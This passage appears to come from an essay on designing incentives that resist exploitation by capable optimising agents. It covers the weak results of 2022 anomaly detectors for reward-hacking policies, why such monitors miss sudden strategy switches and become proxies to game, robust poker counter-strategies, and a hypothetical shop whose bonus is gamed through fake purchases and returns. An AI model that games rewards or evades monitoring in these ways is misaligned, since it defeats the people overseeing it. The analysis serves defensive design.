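Every detector fell below 60% on at least one task. Both averages did little better than guessing in the third row, where larger networks left a car standing on the slip road. The samples are tiny. The first row has seven harmful policies and three acceptable ones, so each of the 21 pairs changes the score by almost five points. The benchmark also leaves out policies that were hard to classify, which probably makes the task easier than real monitoring.

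These detectors were simple first attempts from 2022, and better ones may be possible. But any detector of this kind measures how much an agent's behaviour differs from a trusted policy's, not whether the difference is harmful, so it could also flag an agent for driving better than a mediocre trusted policy. A designer would have few known failures to help set the cut-off for raising the alarm. If developers trained policies to satisfy the detector, it would become another proxy for the policies to exploit, as Pan and colleagues recognise.

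A sudden change is even harder to catch in time, because an agent's behaviour may look normal until it switches to the harmful strategy, and the detector can then raise an alarm only after the switch. That may be soon enough for a tax rule that loses a little money each week, but the attacker who emptied Beanstalk needed only one transaction once the vote could take effect.

### Known agents against unknown ones

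A designer who has tested a rule in these ways still has to decide how much performance against today's agents to give up for protection against others. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007) describe a way to control this trade-off in poker. They start with a possibly inaccurate model of an opponent, assume that the opponent follows it with probability $p$ and can otherwise play any strategy, and solve the resulting game. The solution, called a restricted Nash response, is the best response to the model at $p = 1$ and an equilibrium strategy that does not depend on the model at $p = 0$.

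They built such strategies against several poker programs, choosing $p$ so that a perfect opponent could win only about 100 units a hand from each strategy in their simplified version of the game. A unit is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player who always folds loses 750 units a hand. The table compares each strategy's result against its target program with its average result against all eight programs in the test.

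| Target program | Best response: target / average | Restricted Nash: target / average | Near-equilibrium: target / average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −129 | 85 / 43 | 36 / 56 |
| S1399 | 118 / −11 | 112 / 58 | 68 / 56 |
| A80 | 1,048 / −148 | 293 / 46 | 41 / 56 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −142 | 582 / 78 | 93 / 56 |

The best response to PsOpti4 won 52 units more from it than the restricted response did, but lost heavily to the other seven programs. If those seven are equally common, the best response is better than the restricted response only when PsOpti4 is the opponent in more than about 80% of hands. The near-equilibrium strategy is better than the restricted response when PsOpti4 is the opponent in less than about 31% of hands.

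The restricted responses also helped against unfamiliar opponents. Johanson and colleagues built a player that switched among four of these responses during a match, depending on which was winning. Against two competition programs that had not been used to make the responses, this player won more than the near-equilibrium strategy did. A similar player that used best responses instead did poorly.

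An incentive designer could choose the design that maximises

$$p\,W(d,A) + (1-p)\min_{a\in X(d)} W(d,a)$$

where $A$ is the behaviour of the known agents and $X(d)$ the set of responses to guard against. For any positive $p$, no other design with at least as good a worst case can do better against the known agents, because it would then have a higher total. The difficulty is finding the worst case. An exploiter that misses it makes a fragile design look safe at every value of $p$.

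### Two bonus schemes

Suppose an online shop wants to reward its sellers, who use software to run their accounts. Design A pays a bonus for high customer ratings. Under design B, sellers pay the shop a $10 fee on each sale and get $3 back as a bonus. The shop searches for a design using programs that can try 1,000 or 10,000 strategies, and saves programs that can try 100,000 strategies for one final test. The table shows the shop's weekly profit per seller.

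| Design | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | 100,000 tries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (ratings) | $100 | $96 | $80 | $92 |
| B (sales) | $88 | $87 | $86 | $87 |

B earns $6 more than A against the strongest programs. A does better during the search and has the better average over all three levels, but that average gives a third of the weight to the weakest programs, which sellers will soon stop using. The trend also favours B. A's profit fell by $4 and then by $16, so if the losses keep quadrupling, it will fall by another $64, to $16, at a million tries, while B's will slip to $85.

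The shop picks B. But when sellers get programs that can try a million strategies, B's profit drops to $20, while A would still have earned $76. Under A, sellers were sending customers small gifts in return for good ratings. The programs with 100,000 tries had almost found the most profitable gift, so better programs could gain little more.

Under B, the new programs open a second account, buy their own goods and then return them. The purchase alone loses a seller $7, because the fee is $10 and the bonus is only $3. Returning the goods gets the $10 back, and the seller keeps the $3. Weaker programs that tried the purchase without the return lost money and gave up, so the trick didn't show up in B's curve. After seeing the sudden shifts in their experiments, Pan and colleagues also warned that extrapolating trends isn't enough to ensure safety.

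The shop could have found the trick with a weak program by giving it a second account and a pending order from that account. The program would have needed to discover only the last step, much as the Go exploiter did better when it started against easier opponents. After finding the trick, the shop could have held back each bonus until the return period ended. But to set up this test, the shop would already have had to suspect that a seller might also be a customer.
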